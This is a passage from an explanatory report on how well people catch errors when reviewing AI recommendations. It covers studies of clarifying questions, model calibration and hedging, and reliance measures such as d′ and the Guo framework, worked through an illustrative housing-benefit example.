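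The puzzle recordings can be studied more closely because the researchers know when a question would have helped. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), the same team gave three models the recorded conversations up to a Helper's instruction and let each choose the next move. With the board shown as a picture, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of instruction turns, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. Nearly all of the questions were specific and about the piece in doubt.

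GPT-5's questions were also reasonably well aimed. They came on 22% of the turns where the original Worker had placed a wrong piece and 11% of those where the piece was right, but most of the wrong-piece turns still had no question. GPT-5.5, the newest of the three models (April 2026), produced questions less often than GPT-5, so newer models do not necessarily produce more. Models released since then may behave differently.

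### What a model's own uncertainty reveals

A model that does not ask which piece the Helper meant may still have measurable uncertainty about it. Poelitz and colleagues measured this uncertainty in two main ways for 554 placements by GPT-4.1, 53% of which were right. They used the token probability, which is the probability the model gave to the piece's number as it wrote its move. They also asked the model separately to spread 100% of its belief over the 24 pieces.

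The token probabilities averaged 97%, far too high for a model that was right about half the time. The elicited beliefs gave the chosen piece 55% on average. Researchers measure calibration error by grouping placements by confidence and averaging the gaps between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The error was 0.44 for the token probabilities and 0.15 for the elicited beliefs.

Better calibration hardly helped to find the errors, though. In a random pair of one right and one wrong placement, the elicited belief was higher for the right one about 65% of the time and the token probability about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference between the two measures could easily be due to chance. A simple statistical correction also reduced the token probabilities' calibration error to 0.16, so asking the model for its beliefs is not the only way to improve calibration.

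The researchers then changed the puzzles to see what made the model less certain. They measured how widely its belief was spread with the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the belief that piece i is the one meant. If the belief is split evenly among n pieces, H equals ln n. As instructions went from naming the exact piece to "Place the next piece", the share of wrong placements rose from 0% to 77%. Entropy rose from 1.29 to 2.77, which is like going from an even split among about 4 pieces to one among about 16.

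Adding look-alikes to the board, by contrast, raised wrong placements from 19% to 50% but barely changed entropy. The belief often moved to one of the look-alikes instead of spreading over the similar pieces, and the model then chose the wrong piece almost as confidently as it would have chosen the right one.

This result is a problem for reviewers, who can usually see that an instruction was vague but are less likely to know that the system had several similar files or customers to choose from. The model's stated uncertainty gives the least warning in the second case.

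### Whether people notice the wrong piece

Poelitz and colleagues next tested how well a human partner could interpret the model's messages. They showed 210 people recordings in which the Helper could not see the board, and asked them to take the Helper's place. For each placement, participants judged how likely it was to be right and how confident the Worker sounded. They then chose whether to accept it, have it changed, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. Only about 36% of the placements were right.

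Each participant saw one of five versions, which had the same placements but differed in the messages or in whether the board was visible.

| What participants saw | Right placements accepted | Wrong placements accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The Worker's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| The same, with hedges placed by the researchers | 73.7% | 36.4% |
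| The same, with hedges placed by the model's uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

With only the original messages, people accepted right and wrong placements equally often, and their ratings of how likely each placement was to be right were no better than guessing. This is unsurprising because the Worker often repeated the Helper's words. If the Helper asks for the striped piece and the Worker reports placing the striped piece, the message is the same whichever striped piece it placed.

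A precise description of the piece gave people something to compare with the target. With it, they accepted far fewer wrong placements and almost as many right ones. The description did not make the Worker sound less confident, so the improvement came from the information about the piece, not from people trusting the Worker less in general.

Adding hedges (expressions of uncertainty) cut acceptance of wrong placements to 36%, while people still accepted 74% of the right ones. That is about as good as seeing the board. But the researchers knew which placements were wrong, and hedged about half of those and none of the right ones. No real system could do this, because a system that knew which of its moves were wrong would not make them. The 36% therefore reflects how people respond to warnings that are never false alarms. People still accepted about a third of the hedged placements.

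The fourth version used the model's own elicited uncertainty instead of the researchers' knowledge. It added a hedge whenever entropy passed a threshold, which the researchers had set so that hedges would be about as common as errors in the full set of recordings. The hedges fell on 29 wrong placements and 13 right ones. Hedges placed at random would have done almost as well, since nearly two thirds of all the placements were wrong.

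These hedges led people to reject many correct placements. They accepted 49% of the correct placements that carried a hedge, compared with 87% when they saw the same placements with only a description. They accepted 62% of the wrong placements that carried no hedge, compared with 56% with only a description. The missing hedge may have reassured people, but the difference is small and could be due to chance.

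Overall, participants separated right from wrong much less well with the model's hedges than with the researchers' hedges. They also did somewhat worse than people who saw only the description, though that difference was not statistically significant. Poelitz and colleagues conclude that badly aimed hedges can do more harm than good. A safer conclusion is that these hedges brought no benefit beyond that of the description.

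Participants also rated how smoothly the pair had worked together. The group that could not tell right from wrong gave the highest score, 4.1 out of 5, and the group that could see the board gave the lowest, 3.0. An organisation that chose its software by such ratings would have picked the worst version.

The experiment has two limits that matter in practice. Participants judged recordings, so when they chose to ask a question, they got no answer. The descriptions also matched the piece that was on the board. A model that misreads a picture could instead describe the piece it was supposed to place, and the reviewer would then have a precise but false description.

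### Training models to ask

Several groups have tried to train models to ask questions at the right moment. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) uses shopping conversations in which a customer mentions an item, such as "that jacket", and the model must either name the item or ask about one of its attributes. The model gains 1 point for a right answer, loses 1 for a wrong one, and loses 0.1 for each question. Guessing between two jackets therefore scores 0 on average, while asking one question that identifies the right one and then answering correctly scores 0.9.

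Without training, a small open model asked a question on 52% of the requests that needed none and didn't ask one on 74% of the ambiguous requests. Most of its questions were offers, such as to add an item to the cart. The model scored lower than a program that never asks. After training on the choices of an ideal questioner, it asked on every ambiguous request and on none of the clear ones. Two standard reinforcement-learning methods did not improve on this result. The study's own method, which trains only the choice between asking and answering, matched it.

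These results look better than they are, because the software gave the model a list of the items the customer might mean. The list had one item for a clear request and several for an ambiguous one, so the model could count the items to decide whether to ask. In the puzzle, the hard part was recognising that more than one piece fitted.

Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, did not supply such a list. They took ordinary exam questions and removed facts that the answer depends on, such as a patient's age, or added false claims that the model had to correct. Their training penalises answering too early most heavily, and also penalises irrelevant questions. They report that accuracy improved and that the models asked for more of the missing facts.

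In both experiments, a program played the user. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) also simulates the user, with a language model that is told what the user wants and answers the questions. Real users can be vague or wrong, as Khebour and Krishnaswamy point out, and they may lose patience. They may also lack the information to answer. The Helper in the puzzle doesn't know which other pieces are on the table, so a useful question has to name the alternatives.

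### Asking for a restatement

Reviewers can't count on the system to ask, so they need their own check. They can have the system restate the object it worked on, the goal and the action it took, using specific words that weren't in the instruction. Repeating the instruction doesn't show that the system understood it, because the system could repeat it even if it had chosen the wrong object.

In the housing claim, the officer has read the sister's letter about the €400 loan and writes, "Leave out the money from her sister and redo March."

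| | An echo | A restatement the officer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Object | "The money from her sister." | "The transfer of €400 that arrived on 9 March." |
| Goal | "To redo March." | "To decide whether her income in March was above €1,400, not counting loans." |
| Action | "I have left it out." | "I took €400 off €1,650. Her income is now €1,250, and the draft approves the claim." |

Suppose the sister also sent €150 on 23 March as a birthday present. The echo would be consistent with the system having removed either transfer or both. The restatement shows which one the system removed, so the officer can check the date and amount against the bank statement.

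The comparison has to be with the bank statement, not with the instruction, which the system could have copied. It is better still if the software takes the date and amount from the changed record, because a model can correctly describe an action it did not take. Letting the officer open the record directly is better than any description. Similarly, in the puzzle, a view of the board was at least as good as the best messages.

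The officer should also ask the system what else the instruction could have meant. If the system lists both transfers, the officer learns of the look-alike, which the system's stated confidence might not have revealed. If it lists only one, there may still be others, so the officer should look through the statement for them. After a correction, the officer should repeat the check on the next claim that raises the same point, in case the correction has not carried over.

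There is evidence for only part of this procedure. Poelitz and colleagues tested descriptions of the object, and people who had them still accepted 57% of the wrong placements. None of these studies tested restatements of the goal or lists of alternatives. The check also takes time, so it makes sense to keep it for claims where a different reading of the instruction would change the decision.

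## Scoring whether a review catches errors

Suppose the city tests its housing software on 100 past claims for which it already knows the right answer. In each claim, the person either qualifies or does not. The software recommends the right outcome for 80 claims and the wrong one for 20. One officer reviews the recommendations with AI-only support. An equally skilled colleague reviews the same claims with an explanation next to each recommendation. The figures below are made up, but they follow the pattern that Bansal and colleagues found, in which explanations often helped when the system was right and hurt when it was wrong.

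| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 64 of 80 | 74 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Errors detected | 10 | 4 |
| Right final decisions | 74 | 78 |

Accuracy rises from 74% to 78% with the explanations, but the second officer detected only 4 errors, compared with the first officer's 10. Someone who looked only at accuracy would keep the explanations despite this drop. Both officers also did worse than the software alone, which would have been right 80 times.

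Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues explain how accuracy can rise while reviewing gets worse. They work out what to expect from a reviewer who cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones. If the system is right with probability p, and the reviewer accepts a share A of its recommendations at random, then in a two-option task

expected accuracy = A × p + (1 − A) × (1 − p)

The first officer accepted 74 recommendations and the second accepted 90. Accepting recommendations at random at those rates would give accuracies of 64.4% and 74.0%. The first officer did 9.6 percentage points better than chance, and the second did 4.0 points better. The second officer's accuracy was higher only because that officer accepted more recommendations.

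Reviewers can also reach the same accuracy in very different ways. If a system is right 70% of the time, one reviewer can reach 70% by accepting every recommendation. Another can reach 70% by accepting only 40% of the recommendations, all of them correct, and rejecting every error along with many correct answers.

### Judgement and willingness to accept

Signal detection theory gives separate figures for how well people tell two things apart and how readily they say yes. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs. Let H be the share of right recommendations that the reviewer accepts, and F the share of wrong ones. The measure of discrimination, called d′ ("d-prime"), is

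d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.84. For the first officer, d′ is 0.84 − 0 = 0.84. For the second, H is 92.5%, which converts to 1.44, and F is 80%, so d′ is 1.44 − 0.84 = 0.60. A reviewer who accepts right and wrong recommendations at the same rate has a d′ of 0, whatever that rate is.

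The companion measure is response bias:

c = −½ × [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]

A negative value means that the reviewer leans towards accepting. The officers' values are −0.42 and −1.14, so explanations made the second officer much readier to accept. That is not a fault in itself. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond AI advice* that people less accurate than the system often do better by accepting more of its advice.

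Berger and colleagues applied these measures to ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos. When people's own answer differed from the system's, they adopted the system's answer 34% of the time when it was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Four of the datasets included explanations, in 16 conditions, but the explanations did not clearly raise d′ overall.

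The used-car experiment shows why a combined score can mislead. In Mishra and colleagues' study, explanations raised the score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one way of presenting the advice and 3.8 with another. The acceptance rates for all participants correspond to a d′ of about 0.27 without explanations and 0.35 with them. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the researchers warn against taking the higher score as evidence of better discrimination.

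d′ has no finite value when a reviewer accepts all or none of the right recommendations, or all or none of the wrong ones, because Φ⁻¹ is then infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measures how well people tell AI teammates from human ones, uses a common correction that adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the number of cases before dividing. This can mislead when wrong recommendations are much rarer than right ones. An officer who approved all 100 housing recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong, without reading them would get corrected rates of 80.5/81 and 20.5/21, giving a d′ of about 0.52. Anyone using the correction should therefore look at the raw counts too. A real trial would also need many more than 20 errors to establish a fall from 0.84 to 0.60.

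### When one mistake costs more than the other

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, and d′ does not depend on costs at all. Suppose the city sends out accepted drafts immediately, while a senior officer rechecks rejected ones. Rejecting a right draft then causes a delay, but accepting a wrong one may leave a family without money for rent. If a wrongly rejected draft costs 1 unit and an accepted error costs k units, then

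total cost = right recommendations rejected + k × wrong recommendations accepted

| | Right ones rejected | Wrong ones accepted | Cost if k = 1 | Cost if k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 0 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Officer without explanations | 16 | 10 | 26 | 66 |
| Officer with explanations | 6 | 16 | 22 | 86 |

Explanations prevent 10 wrongful rejections and add 6 accepted errors, so they do more harm than good when an accepted error costs more than about 1.7 times (10/6) as much as a wrongful rejection. The cost ratio also determines whether the review is worth having. If the two mistakes cost the same, the city would do better to use the software alone. If an accepted error costs five times as much, the city should keep the officer and drop the explanations. These comparisons leave out the officer's salary.

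Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, give a method for the same three-way comparison of a person alone, a person with AI and AI alone. The two kinds of wrong decision can be weighted differently. They applied the method to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges decide whether to require cash bail from arrested people or release them on a signature. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw a recommendation based on a risk score.

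Judges' decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when they had not seen it and 75.5% when they had. Seeing it therefore influenced their decisions but did not change how often they were wrong. Following the recommendation in every case would have produced worse results than the judges' decisions, mainly by requiring cash bail from more people who would have caused no trouble if released.

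Scoring such decisions is harder than scoring past housing claims. When a judge requires cash bail, nobody learns how the defendant would have behaved if released on a signature. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore can't calculate the judges' error rate, but random assignment lets them estimate how much seeing the recommendation changes it.

### The common measures and their gaps

Researchers use several simpler measures, and each leaves out something that matters to a reviewer.

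| Measure | How to calculate it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with correct advice | Share of right recommendations that the reviewer accepts | What the reviewer does with wrong ones. Accepting everything gives 100%. |
| Error detection rate | Share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects | The right answers that the reviewer also rejects. Rejecting everything gives 100%. |
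| Error recovery rate | Share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer replaces with the right answer | Whether a reviewer who failed to recover missed the error or noticed it but could not solve the problem. |
| Weight on advice | (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate) | Whether the advice was any good. |

Detection and recovery differ only when there are more than two possible answers. With four possible answers, an officer might detect 10 of 20 errors but find the right answer for only 6 of those 10. The error detection rate would be 50% and the error recovery rate 30%.

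Weight on advice applies to numerical answers. If someone values a car at €8,000, sees the system's estimate of €10,000 and settles on €9,500, they have moved €1,500 of the €2,000 between the two estimates, so the weight is 0.75. That move improves their estimate if the car is worth €10,000 but worsens it if the car is worth €8,000. The measure is undefined when the first estimate and the advice are the same.

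The first three measures need to be reported in pairs. In the experiment with law school admission questions in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people who saw the model's predicted probabilities recovered from 35.0% of its errors, compared with 27.5% for people who saw only its predictions. But they also agreed with fewer of its right answers, 55.0% compared with 62.5%, and their overall accuracy was slightly lower. Researchers often report only one measure from a pair. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured overreliance and 8 measured underreliance, so at least 5 measured overreliance without underreliance.

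### Adding the reviewer's first answer

The rates at which a reviewer accepts right recommendations and rejects wrong ones can't show whether the system changed the reviewer's mind. An officer who ignored the software but judged well alone would do well on both. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people for an answer before showing them the advice, then let them revise it.

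Suppose both housing officers had done this and had given the same first answers:

| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's first answer the same as the software's | 50 | 8 |
| Officer's first answer different | 30 | 12 |

On their own, the officers would have been right on 62 claims: the 50 where both were right and the 12 where only the officer was. Schemmer and colleagues leave out the 58 claims on which the officer and the software agreed from the start. For the others they calculate two rates:

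relative AI reliance = times the person switched to right advice ÷ times the person was wrong and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = times the person kept a right answer ÷ times the person was right and the advice was wrong

If the officers never changed an answer that matched the software's, the first officer switched to right advice on 14 of 30 claims (47%) and kept a right answer despite wrong advice on 10 of 12 (83%). The second officer switched on 24 of 30 (80%) and kept a right answer on 4 of 12 (33%). Explanations made the second officer more likely to accept the software's advice, whether it was right or wrong.

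These measures leave out the eight claims where the officer and the software made the same mistake. Scoring by outcomes would count all eight as overreliance, although the software did not mislead the officer, who would have made the same mistakes alone. Eight people still got the wrong decision, so an audit also needs the error detection rate.

High relative self-reliance is also easy to misread, because someone who switched at random in 30% of disagreements would have a relative self-reliance of 70% and a relative AI reliance of 30%. The two rates add up to 100% for anyone who switches at random, so only a higher sum suggests that a person can tell good advice from bad. The housing officers' sums are 130% and 113%.

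In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI system that was wrong on half of them. With AI-only support, participants switched to right advice 29.6% of the time (relative AI reliance) and kept their own right answer against wrong advice 71.9% of the time (relative self-reliance). The researchers took the second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But participants switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as to right advice, so reluctance to change their answers would explain both figures.

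Highlighting the words that influenced the system raised relative AI reliance to 38.9%, an increase of borderline statistical significance. Relative self-reliance was 69.5%, not significantly different from its level without highlights. The sum of the two measures rose from about 101% to 108%, which is some evidence that the highlights improved discrimination.

Other explanations have moved the two rates in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw similar examples switched to right advice more often than people who saw only feature-based explanations. They also kept their own right answers less often than people who saw no explanation, which a study measuring only the first rate would have missed. The sizes of both effects are very uncertain, with estimates of about 0 to 33 percentage points for the first and 1 to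 25 for the second.

### Why trust ratings are no substitute

Reviewers' ratings of how far they trust a system can miss changes in their behaviour, although they are much easier to collect than scores of their decisions. Schemmer and colleagues asked people to rate their trust on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 4.45 without highlights and 4.40 with them, although people who saw highlights followed correct advice more often.

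Ratings are somewhat related to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they would rely on the system more did follow its advice more often. The correlation was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. People who used the underlying evidence in their decisions tended to give lower ratings, while those who used the system's explanations tended to give higher ones. An organisation that tried to raise its ratings could therefore discourage the checking it wants.

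Even a perfect prediction of how often people follow a system would not show whether they follow it at the right times. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may trust a system highly because it agrees with them. Ratings and performance go together in some experiments, such as the one with law school admission questions, but nobody could know this without measuring performance.

### Separating too much reliance from poor choices

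Guo and colleagues go further than counting good and bad switches. They compare a reviewer with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and always chooses whichever is more likely to be right, the person's first answer or the system's recommendation. Because the ideal decision-maker is also limited to these two options, the comparison measures only how well the reviewer chooses between them.

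In the housing claims, suppose the 42 disagreements fall into two visible groups. In 30 of them, the file contains no letters, and the software is right in 27. In the other 12, the file contains a letter that the software could not read, and the officer's first answer is right in 9. On another 50 claims, both were right from the start, and these count towards every total below.

Guo and colleagues first calculate the **reliance level**, which is how often the reviewer follows the system when the two disagree:

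γ = Pr(final answer = system's answer | system's answer ≠ person's first answer)

The first officer followed the software in 16 of 42 disagreements, or 38%. The second did so in 32, or 76%.

The **rational baseline**, R₀, is the higher of two scores, one from always using the person's answer and the other from always using the system's. The officers alone would get 62 claims right and the software 80, so R₀ is 80. A reviewer has to score above 80 to achieve complementary performance.

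The **rational benchmark**, R, is the result of the best choice in each case given the visible information:

R = average over cases of max(expected score of the person's answer, expected score of the system's answer)

The ideal officer follows the software when there is no letter and their own answer when there is one. This gives 27 + 9 right answers in the disagreements. Adding the other 50 right answers makes R 86. The ideal officer's reliance level is 30 of 42, or 71%. By this standard, the first officer relies on the software too little and the second slightly too much. The difference between R and R₀, written Δ, is 6, which is the most that combining the two can add.

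The **benchmark held to the observed reliance level**, Rᵐ, is the best possible result for someone who follows the system exactly as often as the real reviewer did. An ideal officer who could follow the software only 16 times would do so in files without letters and be right 14.4 times on average. Keeping their own answer would add 1.4 correct decisions in the other 14 files without letters and 9 in the 12 files with letters. Adding the 50 agreed claims brings Rᵐ to 74.8. At the second officer's reliance level, Rᵐ is 85.0.

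The gap between the real result, B, and the benchmark then divides into two parts:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) ÷ Δ

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) ÷ Δ

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance level | 38% | 76% |
| Best result at that level (Rᵐ) | 74.8 | 85.0 |
| Actual result (B) | 74 | 78 |
| Reliance loss | 11.2 ÷ 6 = 1.87 | 1.0 ÷ 6 = 0.17 |
| Discrimination loss | 0.8 ÷ 6 = 0.13 | 7.0 ÷ 6 = 1.17 |

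The first officer followed the software too rarely, but chose when to follow it almost as well as possible. The second followed it about the right number of times, but often on the wrong claims. Knowing how accurate the software is might help the first officer, while the second needs a way to recognise the claims the software gets wrong, such as a notice on files that contain letters.

The example also shows why Guo and colleagues object to calling every accepted error overreliance. The ideal officer accepts 11 of the software's 20 errors. Eight are mistakes the officer would have made anyway, and three come from files without letters, where the software is right nine times in ten and the officer can't see which recommendations are wrong. The first officer accepted only 10 errors and would therefore rank above the ideal one if we counted only accepted errors. But the first officer also rejected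 16 correct recommendations, compared with 3 for the ideal officer.

They also object that such a count treats all accepted errors alike. Following a system that was almost certainly wrong is a worse mistake than following one that was only slightly less likely to be right than oneself. Guo and colleagues measure losses by expected payoff, so the worse mistake counts for more. The payoff can also measure something other than accuracy. For example, the city could treat a wrongful refusal as worse than a wrongful payment, which would change the ideal officer's choices.

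The framework is harder to apply to real cases than to two groups. If every case is a different text, nobody can observe how often the system is right on that text. Guo and colleagues therefore estimate upper and lower bounds for the benchmark. For the upper bound, they treat each case as its own group, so the ideal decision-maker gets every disagreement right. That would raise R for the housing claims from 86 to 92. For the lower bound, they group similar cases and test the estimate on data they had set aside.

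The framework is also limited because it assumes that reviewers form their own answer and consider the system's, which hurried people may not do. It does not cover a reviewer who settles on a third answer. Discrimination loss can come from reviewers misjudging either the system or themselves, and the calculation does not separate the two. Guo and colleagues admit that efforts to reduce one kind of loss will probably affect the other.

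### What happened when researchers rescored old experiments

Guo and colleagues used the framework to reanalyse three earlier experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from a system far more accurate than they were. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little from combining people's judgments with the system's, so no explanation could have produced much complementary performance. Telling people the system's accuracy still worked better than showing them a heatmap of influential words. Reliance loss was similar in the two groups, but people who knew the accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss.

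The second was Bansal and colleagues' experiment with law school admission questions, in which people and the system together outperformed either alone but achieved only a small part of the possible improvement. Participants followed the system more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss. The reanalysis suggests that making people more cautious in general, a natural remedy for the overreliance Bansal and colleagues had suspected, would have helped little, and that people needed help recognising which answers to doubt.

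In the third experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the system's prediction immediately, while others had to make their own first. The original researchers found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. Measured against the benchmarks, people who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Asking for a first answer, which both Schemmer's measures and this framework need, may therefore change the behaviour researchers are trying to measure.

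## Designing an experiment on human review

We assumed that the two housing officers were equally skilled. A real city could not assume this, so it would need to include many officers and choose at random which of them see explanations. Random assignment spreads skill, patience and opinions about the software roughly evenly across the groups. If the groups' results then differ by more than chance would produce, the explanations are the likely cause.

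Practical problems can undo random assignment. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants received advice from either another person or a language model. When no human partner turned up within three minutes, the researchers moved the participant to the language-model group, which gained 66 of its 141 members this way. People who take part at quiet hours may differ from the rest, which makes any difference between the groups harder to interpret.

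### Which groups to compare

A full experiment gives four results: the person alone, the system alone, the person with AI support but no explanation, and the person with AI support and an explanation. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) includes all four. Participants judged from photographs of meals whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients.

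| | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 46% |
| AI-only support | 68% |
| Support with an explanation | 74% |
| System alone | 75% |

Leaving out any of these rows would change the conclusion. Without the row for AI-only support, the explanations would seem to have raised accuracy by 28 percentage points, although the recommendations account for 22 of them. Without the row for the person alone, researchers could not tell that the system had helped. Without the row for the system alone, 74% would look like a success, although people could have done just as well by accepting every recommendation. Researchers can calculate the system's own accuracy from the cases, without participants.

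The gap between the first two rows can be even larger. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* also used picture puzzles in which people work out a missing panel. People alone solved 24.6% of them, while the four groups with AI support solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. None of the additions to the bare prediction made a significant difference, but without the group that saw only the prediction, they might have appeared to double accuracy.

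Ideally, the groups differ in only one respect. In the puzzle experiment, the group given written explanations saw predictions from one model, while the AI-only group saw a mixture from two. Both sets of predictions were right 60% of the time, but one may have contained errors that were easier to spot. Researchers can also add groups to test other kinds of support. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) included a group that explored the system's evidence without seeing a recommendation.

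### When the advice appears

In many experiments, such as that of Schemmer and colleagues, participants give an answer before they see the AI's advice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) also had participants report their confidence both before and after the advice. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, and *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* describes the eight resulting patterns. An experiment that doesn't record the first answer can distinguish only four patterns.

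However, asking for a first answer may change how people use the advice, as the experiment on predicting arrests suggested. It also shows them that someone is tracking how often they adopt recommendations, which is partly why *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) used this sequence. That suited a study of how workers want to look to others, but it could distort a study of ordinary reviewing. Guo and colleagues describe a variant in which participants go through all the cases alone and then repeat them with advice, so the advice can't influence their first answers.

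Showing the advice immediately is closer to how most offices work, but it makes reliance hard to distinguish from ordinary agreement. Researchers also have to record when people answer. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment with medical emergencies, recommendations appeared only at the end of each case description. In 31 of the 102 instances with an incorrect recommendation, the participant answered and moved on before it appeared. Anyone who looked only at the answers might have concluded that these participants had resisted bad advice.

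A staged reveal separates the recommendation from the explanation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* had 27 people answer each puzzle three times:

| | Right answers | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any advice | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the prediction | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The prediction improved people's answers, while the explanation only made them more confident. But everyone saw an explanation at the third stage, so some of the added confidence could have come from thinking about the puzzle again. People who have already answered twice may also be reluctant to change their answer. A group that answered three times without an explanation would help show how much of the result was due to the explanation.

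### Which cases to use

Researchers can use errors that a real system made or plant their own. Planting lets them control where the errors fall. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of chatbots that ask clarifying questions, every participant received one sound response and two that each broke one requirement. When the chatbot had asked questions first, one error concerned something it had asked about and the other did not, so the researchers could compare how people handled the two.

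Planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than real ones. Buçinca and colleagues simulated their AI system, which in one case mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. A real image model might make less obvious mistakes. The puzzle experiment avoided this problem by using unaltered model outputs for ten chosen puzzles, six of which the model had solved.

Choosing cases in this way still changes how accurate the system appears. A system that fails on four cases in ten gives researchers plenty of errors to study, but it may make participants more suspicious than an officer whose software fails on one in a hundred. Participants could then catch a larger share of errors than officers do at work.

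Participants must also have some way to check the answer. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked people to predict from a table of facts whether someone's income was above a certain level or whether a student would pass a course. Nothing on the screen could confirm either answer. An explanation that fails in such a task might still help a housing officer, who can look at the bank statement.

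### What participants need to know

Researchers often conclude from these experiments that people are biased or rely on AI too much. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, object that many studies don't give participants enough information to work out the correct response, so nobody can say how far people fell short of it. They define the correct response as the best choice given what the participant can see, even if it turns out badly.

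To find that choice, participants need to know the possible outcomes, their options, how each option scores under each outcome, and how likely the outcomes are given what is on the screen. Hullman and colleagues use the example of someone deciding whether to book a flight that may be delayed. They suggest these payoffs:

| | Flight on time | Flight delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Book | +$0.50 | −$1.00 |
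| Do not book | −$0.50 | +$0.80 |

If q is the probability of a delay, the average payoffs are

book: 0.5 × (1 − q) − 1 × q = 0.5 − 1.5q

do not book: −0.5 × (1 − q) + 0.8 × q = −0.5 + 1.3q

Booking is better only when q, the chance of delay, is below about 36%. Suppose the system predicts that a flight will be on time but puts the chance of delay at 40%. With these payoffs, the best response is to go against the prediction and not book, whereas booking would be best if both mistakes were equally bad. Participants who do not know the payoffs therefore cannot tell whether to book.

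Telling people the system's overall accuracy is not enough either. In another version of the example, participants learn that the model is 80% accurate, but not how often flights are delayed. They also see a confidence figure but aren't told exactly what it measures. Suppose the model predicts "on time" for 150 flights and is right on 135 of them, and predicts "delayed" for 50 and is right on 25. Its accuracy is 80%, but its "delayed" predictions are right only half the time. Participants who follow these predictions are reasonably using what the researchers told them.

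Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies published between 2018 and 2021. Their argument applied to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information in at least one condition. Many also paid participants by one rule and judged them by another, or gave an accuracy figure that did not match the cases participants saw.

One could reply that real reviewers seldom have this information, and that they bring knowledge of their own. Hullman and colleagues answer that a researcher who counts on such knowledge is also testing whether it happens to match the researcher's data. Under their argument, researchers can still compare groups. If people who see explanations accept more wrong recommendations than people who do not, the explanations caused the difference. But the researchers cannot claim that either group relied on the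 system too much.

For the housing software, the city could tell officers how often each kind of recommendation is wrong and how it weighs a wrongful refusal against a wrongful payment, then score the officers by the same weights. It also has to decide whether to tell officers the right answer after each claim, since this can change how they use the advice. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* gave feedback only during training, while Marusich and colleagues gave it after every decision, so their participants could keep learning during the test.

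### Testing the real decision

Some experiments replace the decision with a proxy task, usually predicting what the system will answer, on the idea that a good explanation should make the system predictable. Buçinca and colleagues tested whether proxy tasks give the same results as real decisions. They compared two kinds of explanation for the meals, one showing four similar plates and the other listing the main ingredients the system had recognised. In the proxy task, 183 people knew the true fat content and predicted the system's verdict. In the real task, 65 people saw both kinds of explanation and judged the fat content themselves.

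| | Predicting: similar plates | Predicting: ingredients | Deciding: similar plates | Deciding: ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred by | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Right answers when the system erred | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

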